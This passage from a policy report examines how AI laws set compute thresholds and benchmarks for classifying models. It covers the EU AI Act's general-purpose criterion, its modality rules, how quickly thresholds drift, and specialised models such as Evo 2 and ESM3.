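A model's scores also depend on the stage of development at which it is tested. R1-Zero did better than the finished R1 on GPQA Diamond (75.8 against 71.5) but much worse on a test of following instructions (46.6 against 83.3). A law that relies on benchmark scores has to specify whether they come from the released version or from the highest-scoring version at any stage.

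### More computation per answer

A model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations for each token it generates. Its operator can use more compute by letting it reason for longer, or by asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer. This voting works if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

In DeepSeek's tests, a majority vote over 64 answers raised the 7-billion-parameter student model's AIME score from 55.5 to 83.3, well above the 72.6 that the 32-billion-parameter student scored with one answer. If all answers are equally long, the smaller model's 64 answers take 14 times as much arithmetic as the larger model's one, but neither model's training compute changes. Voting raised GPT-4o's score by only four points because the model rarely found the right answer.

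Erben and colleagues treat this kind of computation as a matter for whoever deploys the model, and count it toward the developer's total only if it forms part of training. A benchmark rule can't easily leave it out, because it affects the score. If the pass mark on AIME were 75%, the 7-billion-parameter student would fail with one attempt and pass with 64. The rule would need to fix the number of attempts, the permitted length of reasoning and the tools available.

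### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, which is roughly the rate that researchers have estimated from benchmark scores. An ability that first took C₀ operations then takes C₀ / 6^t after t years. For an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP:

| Years later | Compute for the same ability | Cost at 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | $7 million |
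| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.2 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | $190,000 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | $32,000 |

The costs are based on Heim and Koessler's price for computation, with no adjustment for falling prices. By the third year, the training run's compute would be below even the EU's lower threshold of 10^23.

A lawmaker could divide the threshold by six every year to keep it at the same level of capability, but it would then also cover older models that used compute less efficiently. After two years, it would be low enough to cover GPT-3, a weak model from 2020. The sixfold rate is also only an average. Erben and colleagues point out that measuring efficiency gains in the largest models is prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

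They would use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising it. The compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 would have to rise to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^26 in two years. That is at least 570 times the figure needed to keep ability constant, so no single compute number can both identify the most advanced models and mark a fixed level of ability.

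Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year. The Commission would use its power of designation to cover smaller models that pose systemic risk. Even the higher threshold would soon cover dozens of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. This would save the regulator work, but developers would find it hard to plan, and a leading company could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

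The choice of benchmark depends on the same decision about purpose. To track a fixed level of ability, a regulator needs a test with a fixed pass mark and scores that stay comparable for years. If the regulator wants to find the leading models, the test must be hard enough to separate them, but it can be replaced when they all score near the maximum.

### Which operations to count

A 2025 article by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter identifies three issues. Better accounting would help with only one of them, which is that developers leave operations out.

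Some training operations add far more ability than others. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1 with a high reasoning budget scored 77%. Epoch AI estimates that o1's additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and thinks the same amount of ordinary training would have made almost no difference. This is partly guesswork, because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Epoch AI also found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. Growth that fast can't continue once reasoning training takes up most of the training compute, but until then total training compute will become a less and less reliable measure of ability.

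Developers also spend compute outside the training stages that laws usually count, such as when they use one model to write training text for another. Text written by a stronger model accounted for about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget of phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Laws also generally ignore the compute used to train reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

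The last issue is that a finished model can do more with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, with the same training. Epoch AI therefore thinks periodic updates to the threshold are unlikely to be enough, and suggests research into better compute measures, wider use of evaluations, and rules aimed at companies or particular uses of AI.

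Erben and colleagues tackle the missing operations. They would count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Their answers for common cases are:

| Operation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Games that a model plays against itself to learn | Yes |
| A teacher's calculation of probabilities for a particular student | Yes |
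| The teacher's own earlier training | No |
| Text by another model that any developer could reuse | No |
| Abandoned experiments | No |
| Ten trained models joined into one mixture of experts | Only the largest of the ten |

The rule about self-play can greatly change the compute total. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the operations.

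How to treat reusable text is less certain. Erben and colleagues compare it to a dataset that a developer might buy, and note that the compute needed to produce it is hard to define. One developer may keep the best of 10 generated answers and another the best of 100. However, they acknowledge that Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute.

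Training compute is a poor way to sort the models distilled from R1, whether or not the count includes their teacher's training. The 1.5-billion-parameter student looks trivial if only its own training counts, despite its mathematics score. Including the teacher's training adds up to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than V3's total, to a student that scored only 33.8 in science. A regulator would learn more by testing the student than from either count.

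To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. They chose 20% because two reasonable estimates of the same training run often differ by about that much after averaging. The limit makes more sense for measuring compute than for predicting capability, because all the training that turned V3's base model into R1 would fall under it by the chip-hour estimate.

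### Hooker's critique and the first filter

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as lawmakers have written them, are likely to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and performance is changing, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, and performance on actual tasks has risen fairly regularly for writing code but erratically for many other abilities. She also objects that lawmakers have never justified 10^25 or 10^26, and Erben and colleagues agree that the reasoning should be public.

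Hooker instead proposes an index that combines compute with other measures and selects the top 5 to 10% of models each year. The EU similarly sets its poverty-risk line at 60% of median income, so the line moves as incomes change. Hooker would match benchmarks to the risk. For example, a government worried about biological weapons would use specialised biology tests, perhaps with a general measure such as people's rankings of open-ended answers. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker headed, also recommends thresholds that change over time and measures beyond compute.

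Hooker expects a percentage to give regulators a predictable number of models to examine, but it fixes only their share, a weakness she doesn't address. With 200 models in the ranking, the top 5 to 10% is 10 to 20 models, and with 2,000 it is 100 to 200. The result also depends on whether every minor variant counts as a model, and a developer could push its best model out of the top group by releasing many weak ones.

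Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that although small models sometimes beat larger ones, the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Heim and Koessler likewise defend compute as an easily applied first filter, which does not have to be accurate if a second test follows.

Suppose 10 of 100 models have a dangerous ability, and a compute filter selects 30 models, including 8 of the 10. A perfect second test of those 30 would clear the 22 harmless models but would not cover the other 2 dangerous ones. A filter at 10^25 FLOP would have missed R1.

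How much this matters depends on when a dangerous ability no longer takes much compute to reach. If the ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a filter at 10^25 will catch that model. But other developers could reach the same ability with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year. The filter therefore gives the regulator early warning of a new ability but won't catch every later model that has it.

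The two positions call for different benchmarks. If compute is the first filter, only a few dozen models need testing, so the regulator can run long, expensive tests of specific dangers in which models get tools and many attempts. Hooker's index has to rank every model, large or small, so it needs cheap tests that can distinguish between weak models as well as between strong ones. A regulator that keeps the filter but also wants to catch models like R1 needs a cheap reasoning test for models below the threshold and the expensive tests for any that do unusually well on it.

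## Spring and summer 2025: which modalities count in the EU's definition

In 2025 the European Commission had to explain which models count as general-purpose under the AI Act, including models that generate speech or images instead of text. It combined a compute threshold with a list of modalities and postponed using benchmarks.

### From the April draft to the July guidelines

On 22 April 2025, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI models, opened its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). The office proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its training took more than 10^22 FLOP. It would presume that a model trained with less compute was not general-purpose, and evidence could overturn either presumption.

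The number came from Recital 98 of the Act, which treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. The recital doesn't define "large", so the Office estimated the compute of four existing models with roughly a billion parameters.

In the final guidelines of 18 July 2025, the European Commission raised the threshold tenfold and widened the modalities. A model now counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text. The Commission calls this an "indicative criterion" and allows exceptions in both directions. It also changed the list of reference models:

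| Reference model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | April draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 billion | 3 × 10^21 | Yes | No |
| Language | 1.1 billion | 2 × 10^22 | Yes | No |
| Language | 3.8 billion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Yes | Yes |
| Image | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 (April), 10^23 (July) | Yes | Yes |
| Language | 600 million | 1.3 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| Language | 2.6 billion | 1.5 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
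| Language | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| Language | 2.5 billion | 1.8 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| Language | 1.7 billion | 3.7 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| Language | 1 billion | 6.5 × 10^23 | No | Yes |

The Commission explains that some of the April models were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research. This doesn't show that a model trained with 2 × 10^22 FLOP is less general than one trained with 10^23, and the Commission's annex contains no test results for any of the models.

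The new threshold also fits the recital imperfectly. The 3.8-billion-parameter language model falls below it, despite having almost four times the recital's minimum size. The 600-million-parameter model exceeds it because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. If developers keep training small models on more text, the compute typical of a billion-parameter model will rise again, but a model trained with 10^23 FLOP will be no less general than before.

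Even the higher threshold covers many models. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had found at least 201 models trained with that much compute by summer 2025, and another 126 that might have been.

In April, the AI Office considered benchmarks too immature to classify models reliably, and it wanted a criterion that small companies could check easily. Yet one of its examples depended on benchmarks. A model trained only on speech with 10^23 FLOP would not be presumed general-purpose, because it generated neither text nor images. It would still count as general-purpose if benchmarks showed that it could do a similar range of tasks about as well as a text model.

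The July criterion includes speech, so a model like that no longer needs the comparison. Benchmarks now appear in this part of the guidelines only in a footnote, where the Commission says it may take them into account in future.

### Why language, images and video

The European Commission treats language as special because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, whether they write or speak. In its view, no other modality gives models such a wide range of abilities. This is a good argument for treating text and speech alike, since a model that can explain a contract aloud has much the same ability as one that explains it in writing.

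The argument for images and video is weaker. The Commission concedes that models generating them usually have a narrower range of abilities, but includes them because they can produce a wide variety of visual material. It follows Recital 99, which gives flexible generation of "text, audio, images or video" as typical of general-purpose models. Whether this variety amounts to generality depends on how one counts tasks, since drawing a floor plan, a cartoon and a book cover could be three distinct tasks or one task with three prompts.

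Recital 99 mentions audio without restricting it to speech, but the July criterion counts audio only when it contains language. A model that can produce birdsong, engine noise and orchestral music but not language therefore doesn't meet the criterion, however varied its output. The Commission doesn't explain why it treats variety as sufficient for images but not for sounds.

### What 10^23 FLOP means for images and sound

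Seven of the eight reference models behind the July threshold are language models, one generates images, and none generates audio or video. The image model, which took 200,000 chip-hours to train, is almost exactly at the threshold. In April the Commission assumed that the chips used to train it ran at 56% of their top speed. In July it assumed 50%, which gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP before rounding. At 46% the model would fall just below the threshold. The difference between the estimates at 50% and 46% is well within the 30% error the Commission allows, so a developer could reasonably report a figure on either side of the threshold.

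The amount of data behind 10^23 FLOP also varies with the modality. Many models divide images and sound into tokens, much as language models divide text, and the 6ND formula then gives a rough estimate for them too. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 16.7 trillion tokens. The table converts that into training material, using illustrative token rates:

| Training material | Assumed tokens | Amount needed to reach 10^23 FLOP |
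|---|---|---|
| Text | Counted directly | 16.7 trillion tokens |
| Images | 1,000 per image | 16.7 billion images, counting repeats |
| Speech, divided coarsely | 50 per second | 93 million hours, counting repeats |
| Speech, divided finely | 500 per second | 9.3 million hours, counting repeats |

Two of the Commission's small language models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice the amount in the first row, but 93 million hours of speech would take over 10,000 years to play. A small speech model is therefore much less likely than a small language model to reach the threshold, unless its developer divides the sound very finely or repeats the recordings many times in training. A speech model with 10 billion parameters would need a tenth as many hours.

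The last two rows also show that a model's legal status can depend on how finely its developer divides audio into tokens. Training on the same recordings divided ten times as finely takes ten times the compute. Finer tokens may well improve the sound, but they don't necessarily make the model better at a wider range of tasks.

### Separate thresholds for each modality

The EU AI Act itself mentions modality-specific thresholds, but it does so for the higher tier of models, those with systemic risk. Point (d) of Annex XIII refers to "the state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality". It gives text-to-text, text-to-image and multimodal models as examples, and also lists specific types of input and output, such as biological sequences.

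In March 2025 the European Commission raised the possibility of adding thresholds alongside 10^25 FLOP, but none appear to have been added yet. Its published guidance in April 2026 still gave only the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, whatever the modality.

Point (d) doesn't specify whether the thresholds should measure compute or performance. The difference matters for, say, an image generator that outperforms all its rivals but took only 10^24 FLOP to train. A compute threshold for images could be set low enough to include it, and an image benchmark could identify it directly. Without either, the Commission has to compare the model with "the most advanced" general-purpose models, which an image generator can hardly match because most of them write code and solve mathematical problems.

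Separate thresholds would also have a drawback. If each one followed the best model in its modality, some image model would always count as state of the art, even if no image model posed a serious risk. The Commission would therefore need some evidence of danger as well as a ranking.

### Testing a model in its strongest modality

Outside experts working for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, developed a more direct test of generality. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a model in four broad areas of ability, including comprehension and reasoning. It sets no pass marks and does not represent the Commission's position.

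The experts would test each model in the modality its developer built it for. For instance, they could ask a language model a common-sense question in writing and ask a voice assistant the same question aloud, and both would be tested on the same ability. Feeding a sound file as raw data to a text model would reveal nothing about its common sense, because it never learned to interpret sound.

Many models handle several modalities, and for them the experts add a second rule. Within each area of ability, competence in one modality is enough. If s(d, m) is a model's score in area d when tested in modality m, its result in that area is:

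score in area d = the highest s(d, m) across the model's modalities

Suppose the pass mark for reasoning is 60, and a model scores 80 on written problems but 45 on problems it must solve by drawing. Under the experts' rule, its score is 80 and it passes. If the law required competence in every modality, the lowest score would count and the model would fail.

Requiring a model to score well in every modality it has would also let a developer take a general-purpose text-only model, with a score of 80, outside the definition by attaching a bad image generator. Under the experts' rule, an extra modality can never lower the result, so the rule is harder to evade. It also fits the legal question, since a bad image generator doesn't make a model that reasons well in writing less general.

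Taking the highest score gives a model more chances to pass by luck. If a model that isn't competent has a 10% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, its chance of passing at least one of three is 27%. A regulator could reduce this error by using longer tests or by repeating the test in any modality where the model only just passed.

The rule applies to each area separately, so a model may show its reasoning in text and its ability to search for information in images. The model's output must also be rich enough to reveal the ability. Burden and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that can output only a single bit, yes or no, and so might not be able to show logical reasoning beyond multiple-choice questions.

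That example is a good reason not to treat the number of input modalities as a measure of generality. A medical classifier might take in scans, spoken notes and written records but perform only one narrow task, outputting "refer" or "do not refer". Inputs still affect what a model can do, since a chatbot that can read photographs is useful for more tasks than one that cannot. But the chatbot's written answers would already be enough to show generality.

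Counting inputs as well as outputs also multiplies the number of tests. With text, images, audio and video, there are four possible outputs but 16 input-output pairs. If a model can take in and produce any mixture of the four, there are 15 possible inputs and 15 possible outputs, which make 225 combinations. The experts' rule avoids most of that work, because the tester can stop in each area once the model has shown competence.

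The July criterion is mainly about outputs, although the terms "text-to-image" and "text-to-video" also specify text as the input. The Commission doesn't apply this input requirement consistently. It treats a model that only sharpens existing pictures as meeting the criterion, even though such a model needs no text, and then excludes it as too narrow.

### Tests of understanding images

An image benchmark can test whether a model understands images or whether it can generate them, and a chatbot that reads charts perfectly may be unable to draw one. In a test of understanding, the model answers in words about a picture, and a grader can compare its answer with a correct one. When the model is instead asked to produce a picture from a description, people or another model must judge the result.

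In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests understanding with questions that people find easy. It uses 544 prompts, of which 316 combine an image with text and 228 contain only text. One of the image prompts asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The researchers left out image generation because text answers are easier to grade objectively.

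The prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. Every model answered every prompt six times. From those answers, the researchers calculated the chance that four attempts chosen at random would all be correct. If c of the six answers are correct, that chance is:

(number of ways to choose 4 from c) / (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

With five correct answers, the result is 5/15, or 33%. The researchers then multiply the results for the four prompts in a family, so a model scores well only if it would probably get all 16 attempts right. A single mistake in a family's 24 answers leaves ordinary accuracy at 96% but cuts this reliability score to 33%.

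On single attempts, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. Their reliability scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest reliability score. A law with a pass mark of 95% would therefore classify all five models as competent if it measured single attempts, but none if it measured reliability.

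Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts include an image. Giving models more time to reason also helped much less with vision than with text. The questions were selected to be hard for models, and at least one of five models had answered each original question incorrectly during the test's development. The figures are therefore good evidence of where strong models still make simple mistakes, but not of how often those models misread an ordinary photograph.

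The human results make the pass mark harder to choose. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models got on single attempts across the whole test. A regulator that set the pass mark at typical human accuracy would pass models whose mistakes look absurd to most people.

Other recent tests also find weaknesses in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 short questions in areas such as reading text, counting and visual tracking, all meant to be easy for people, and reports consistent weaknesses in current models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) goes beyond what is visible and asks about things such as past events, hidden objects and people's motives. It classifies 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models on 522 tasks:

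- 53% of the failures came from misperceiving something visible, such as size or direction.
- 41% came from wrong inferences about something the picture didn't show.
- 5% came from faulty logic.

If every model tried every task once, about 68% of first attempts failed. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models got only 2% to 4% of single attempts wrong, though the 24 models behind the 68% figure may have included weaker ones. A law that required competence in "image understanding" without specifying a test would leave the outcome to whoever chose the test.

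Under the experts' rule, these visual mistakes would not stop a strong language model from counting as general-purpose. They would matter a great deal if the rule required competence in every modality. They also matter to a regulator studying a risk that depends on vision, such as a model guiding a novice through laboratory work from photographs.

### Tests of generated images, sound and video

Scores for image generators depend even more on the test. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) compares four models on 48 detailed descriptions. *GenOlympiad* (2026) sets harder problems in nine areas, including physical consistency, symbols, and instructions that contradict everyday experience. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a paper on an open image generator, includes a comparison based on quality, beauty, fidelity, creativity, and how closely pictures follow the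 prompt.

| Model | 48 descriptions | *LLaDA-Image* comparison | *GenOlympiad*, strict | *GenOlympiad*, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 84.8 | 59.5 | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | – | 59.8 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| FLUX.2 (Black Forest Labs) | 82.3 | – | – | – |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 65.7 | – | – | – |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 63.3 | – | – | – |

Nano Banana Pro scores almost twice as high as Nano Banana 2 under *GenOlympiad*'s strict scoring, but the two score nearly the same in the *LLaDA-Image* comparison. A regulator could use the *GenOlympiad* problems to distinguish between the strongest image models, but they are probably too hard for deciding whether a model can produce a wide range of ordinary pictures.

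The set of 48 descriptions has the opposite weakness. It is so small that a few prompts can affect the ranking. One prompt describes a kitchen with exactly four chairs and two stools, and FLUX.2 scored 93.2 on it while Hunyuan 3.0 scored 3.6. If the final score is a simple average, a gap that wide on one prompt changes the difference between two models by 1.9 points, and the top two are only 2.5 points apart.

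Older tests are not an easy substitute. Scores on two established ones, GenEval and DPG-Bench, are increasingly saturated, and their rankings can differ greatly from people's preferences, so *LLaDA-Image* does not rely on them as its main evidence of quality.

Tests of sound also need to separate understanding from generation. The usual measure for transcription is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Three wrong words, one missing and one extra in a 100-word recording give an error rate of 5%. A low rate shows that a model transcribes speech accurately, but a separate test is needed to show whether it can answer questions about a recording. Listeners can rate how natural generated speech sounds, but those ratings don't measure whether the spoken answer is true.

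A test of video understanding might require a model to identify which of two events in a clip happened first. A test of video generation would check whether objects keep their shape and move plausibly, and whether the clip follows the prompt. *Humanity's First Exam* includes neither sound nor video, so a good score on it cannot establish competence in either.

### Four models under the rules

The examples below apply the April draft, the July guidelines and the experts' approach to Llama 3.1 70B and three hypothetical models.

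| Model and training compute | April draft | July guidelines | Experts' approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Presumed general-purpose | Meets the criterion | Written questions |
| Speech-to-speech assistant, 2 × 10^23 | No presumption, but benchmarks could bring it in | Meets the criterion | Spoken questions |
| Text-to-image model, 2 × 10^23 | Presumed general-purpose | Meets the criterion | Problems answered with pictures |
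| Music generator that sings lyrics supplied by the user, 10^24 | No presumption | Meets the criterion, but too narrow to count | Possibly no suitable test |

The text model is easy to classify because its compute, its output and the available tests all support the same classification. Adding a mediocre speech component would not change the result under the guidelines or the experts' rule.

For the speech assistant, a tester could record existing written questions being read aloud and transcribe the spoken replies for grading. The recordings would have to be clear, since a misheard number would look like an arithmetic mistake. The tester should also ignore how pleasant the voice is. If the assistant had taken only 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, it would not meet the July criterion, and a spoken test would be the best evidence that it was still general.

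The Commission and the experts could disagree about the text-to-image model. It meets the July criterion, and the Commission accepts a wide variety of pictures as a sign of generality. The experts would want it to show abilities such as reasoning, so a model could produce excellent pictures on every subject and still fail their test. A tester could ask for a picture of as many apples as there are days in two weeks and check that it contains 14. If it contained 12, the model might have made a mistake in the arithmetic or in the drawing.

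The music generator is an example from the guidelines. The European Commission treats sung lyrics as speech, so the model meets the criterion, but it is not general-purpose if making music is all it does well. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a law firm's analysis, links this result to the user having to supply the words. On that reading, a generator that wrote its own lyrics would be a harder case, especially if it could correctly explain photosynthesis in a song on request. A purely instrumental generator would not meet the criterion, even if its developer used as much compute.

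## 2025: specialised models and how training goals change the tests

DeepSeek-V3 and Evo 2 took similar amounts of compute to train, 3.3 × 10^24 and 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 learned to predict text and can answer the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, learned to predict DNA and cannot take that test because it does not answer questions in English. The two models therefore need different benchmarks, and legal definitions also treat them very differently.

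### Four training goals

A training objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve. For a language model, it is usually the probability, p, that the model gives to the correct next token. The loss is −log p, which falls from 0.69 to 0.11 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Because text covers almost every subject, developers report results on tests as varied as GPQA, MMLU and HumanEval.

A speech transcriber can have the same loss formula as a language model. Both predict text, but the transcriber works from a recording, and the right answer is whatever the speaker said. If the speaker says that Paris is in Spain, the transcript should include that error. More training can make the transcriber better with accents and background noise without teaching it any geography. Its developers report the word error rate.

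Biological sequence models learn from strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA or proteins. Typical tests check whether a model can recognise harmful mutations or predict a protein's shape.

A weather model learns to predict temperature, pressure and wind some hours ahead from current conditions. A common measure of its accuracy is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. If three temperature forecasts are wrong by 1, 2 and 2 degrees, the root-mean-square error is √(9/3), or about 1.7 degrees.

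The table shows how the EU guidelines and the US thresholds would treat a model of each type trained with 10^24 FLOP:

| Model | Typical tests | EU guidelines | US thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | Science, knowledge, programming | Probably general-purpose | Below 10^26 |
| Speech transcriber | Word error rate | Meets the criterion, but too narrow if it only transcribes | Below 10^26 |
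| Biological sequence model | Effects of mutations, protein structure | Does not meet the criterion | Above the 10^23 line for biological data, which lapsed in January 2025 |
| Weather model | Forecast error | Does not meet the criterion | Below 10^26 |

There is no common scale for comparing a word error rate of 5% with a temperature error of 1.7 degrees. The EU avoids that comparison by considering how wide a range of tasks a model can perform. The US order's lower threshold applied to one field its drafters considered dangerous.

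### The Commission's examples of narrow models

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe eight specialised models that are too narrow to count as general-purpose, although each was trained with 10^24 FLOP. This is ten times the compute threshold in the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models. The criterion also requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text.

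| What the model does | Output that meets the criterion | Why it is still not general-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Text | It only transcribes |
| Turns text into speech | Speech | It only reads text aloud |
| Increases the resolution of images | Images | It only sharpens pictures |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | Images | It only repairs pictures |
| Generates music from prompts and lyrics | Speech, in the form of singing | It only makes music |
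| Generates sound effects | Speech of poor quality | It only makes sound effects |
| Plays chess or video games | None | It fails the criterion and only plays games |
| Models weather or physical systems | None | It fails the criterion and only models such systems |

The training goal alone does not exclude a model. Each exclusion applies only if the model can competently perform no more than a narrow set of tasks. The European Commission noted in an earlier set of answers that a model developed or fine-tuned to be especially good at one task may still be general-purpose. Suppose a developer builds a transcriber by attaching an audio component to a large language model. A tester could play it a recorded question and tell it to answer. If it gave good answers on many subjects, it would be general-purpose even though it was built for transcription.

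The guidelines do not specify how many tasks are enough or how to count them. A model that could play 500 different video games would perform 500 tasks by one count, but the Commission treats playing video games as a narrow set of tasks in its example. The sound-effects example comes closest to a test. The Commission judges that model's speech to be poor because, for instance, its content doesn't stay consistent over a short conversation, and a benchmark could measure that consistency.

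Developers must make this judgement themselves before a regulator checks it. The criterion was still in place in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026, so a developer that relies on the exception would be wise to keep test results showing what its model cannot do.

### Evo 2 and ESM3

None of the Commission's eight examples is a biological model, although such models can use as much compute as well-known chatbots. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a model with 40.3 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The paper reports 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, which matches the result of the 6ND formula. *Nature* published the paper in 2026.

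Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter of DNA, much as a language model predicts the next token. Many genomes contain long repetitive stretches, so the developers gave errors there a tenth of the usual weight. Otherwise the model could have lowered its loss by learning to copy repeats.

To test it on a mutation, researchers compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the original and the changed sequence:

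score = log p(changed sequence) − log p(original sequence)

If the changed sequence is a tenth as probable, the score is −2.3. A strongly negative score suggests that evolution has tended to remove such changes, perhaps because they are harmful. The model can make this prediction without examples of diseases.

Brixi and colleagues compared these scores with ClinVar, a database of human mutations that specialists have classified as harmful or harmless. For single-letter changes in protein-coding DNA, Evo 2 came fourth, behind three models that included AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind built specifically for mutations in proteins. Evo 2 came first on insertions, deletions and other larger changes in coding DNA, which AlphaMissense cannot evaluate, and on mutations outside the coding regions. It also did best on SpliceVarDB, which covers mutations that affect how cells cut and join genetic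 messages.

Developers can also train a small classifier on Evo 2's internal representations. This method reached an AUROC of 0.95 on mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. AUROC is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen harmful mutation as more likely to be harmful than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

ESM3, from the US company EvolutionaryScale, works on proteins and has a different objective. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, represent each protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function as tokens. They hide a random selection of the tokens and train the model to fill them in. For one protein, the loss is:

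loss = −(sum of log p over the hidden tokens) / (number of hidden tokens)

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to the correct answers for two hidden tokens, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. Because any part may be hidden, the model learns to predict structure from sequence, sequence from function, and so on.

ESM3 scored 0.895 out of 1 on CAMEO, a benchmark of protein structures, for how well its predictions matched the distances between nearby atoms. An earlier model, ESMFold, scored 0.865. To test whether ESM3 could design proteins, its developer, EvolutionaryScale, had to make them. The company's *ESM3* describes how researchers used the model to design new versions of a protein that glows green in jellyfish. The first 96 designs they tested included an unusual one that glowed 50 times more dimly than natural versions. Starting from that design, they generated and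 tested another 96, and found one that was about as bright as natural versions but shared only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative. Such experiments are better evidence than a computed score, but they are too slow and expensive for a law to require them of every biological model.

ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Hayes and colleagues report a dataset of 771 billion unique tokens. By the 6ND formula, one pass through that data would take only 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that training made about 2.4 passes. A regulator that estimates compute from published dataset sizes needs to know how many times the developer repeated the data.

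### Which biological models the US threshold would have covered

Both models were well above the order's threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences. xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from 2023, exceeded it sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts Evo 2's training compute at about 150 times that of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold would therefore have used about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, far below the threshold.

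| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10^23 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22.5 |
| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10.7 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 9.4 × 10^22 | 0.94 |
| AlphaFold | About 1.5 × 10^22 | 0.15 |

The smaller Evo 2 has 6.5 billion parameters, which puts it just below the threshold. If that number is rounded to 7 billion, as in the model's name, the formula gives 1.008 × 10^23, just above the threshold. The model used a 24th of the larger Evo 2's compute but came fifth on the ClinVar test, one place behind the larger model.

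ESM3 appeared in June 2024, while the order was in force, and Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after it lapsed. California's and New York's laws have only the 10^26 threshold, which is 44 times the compute used to train Evo 2.

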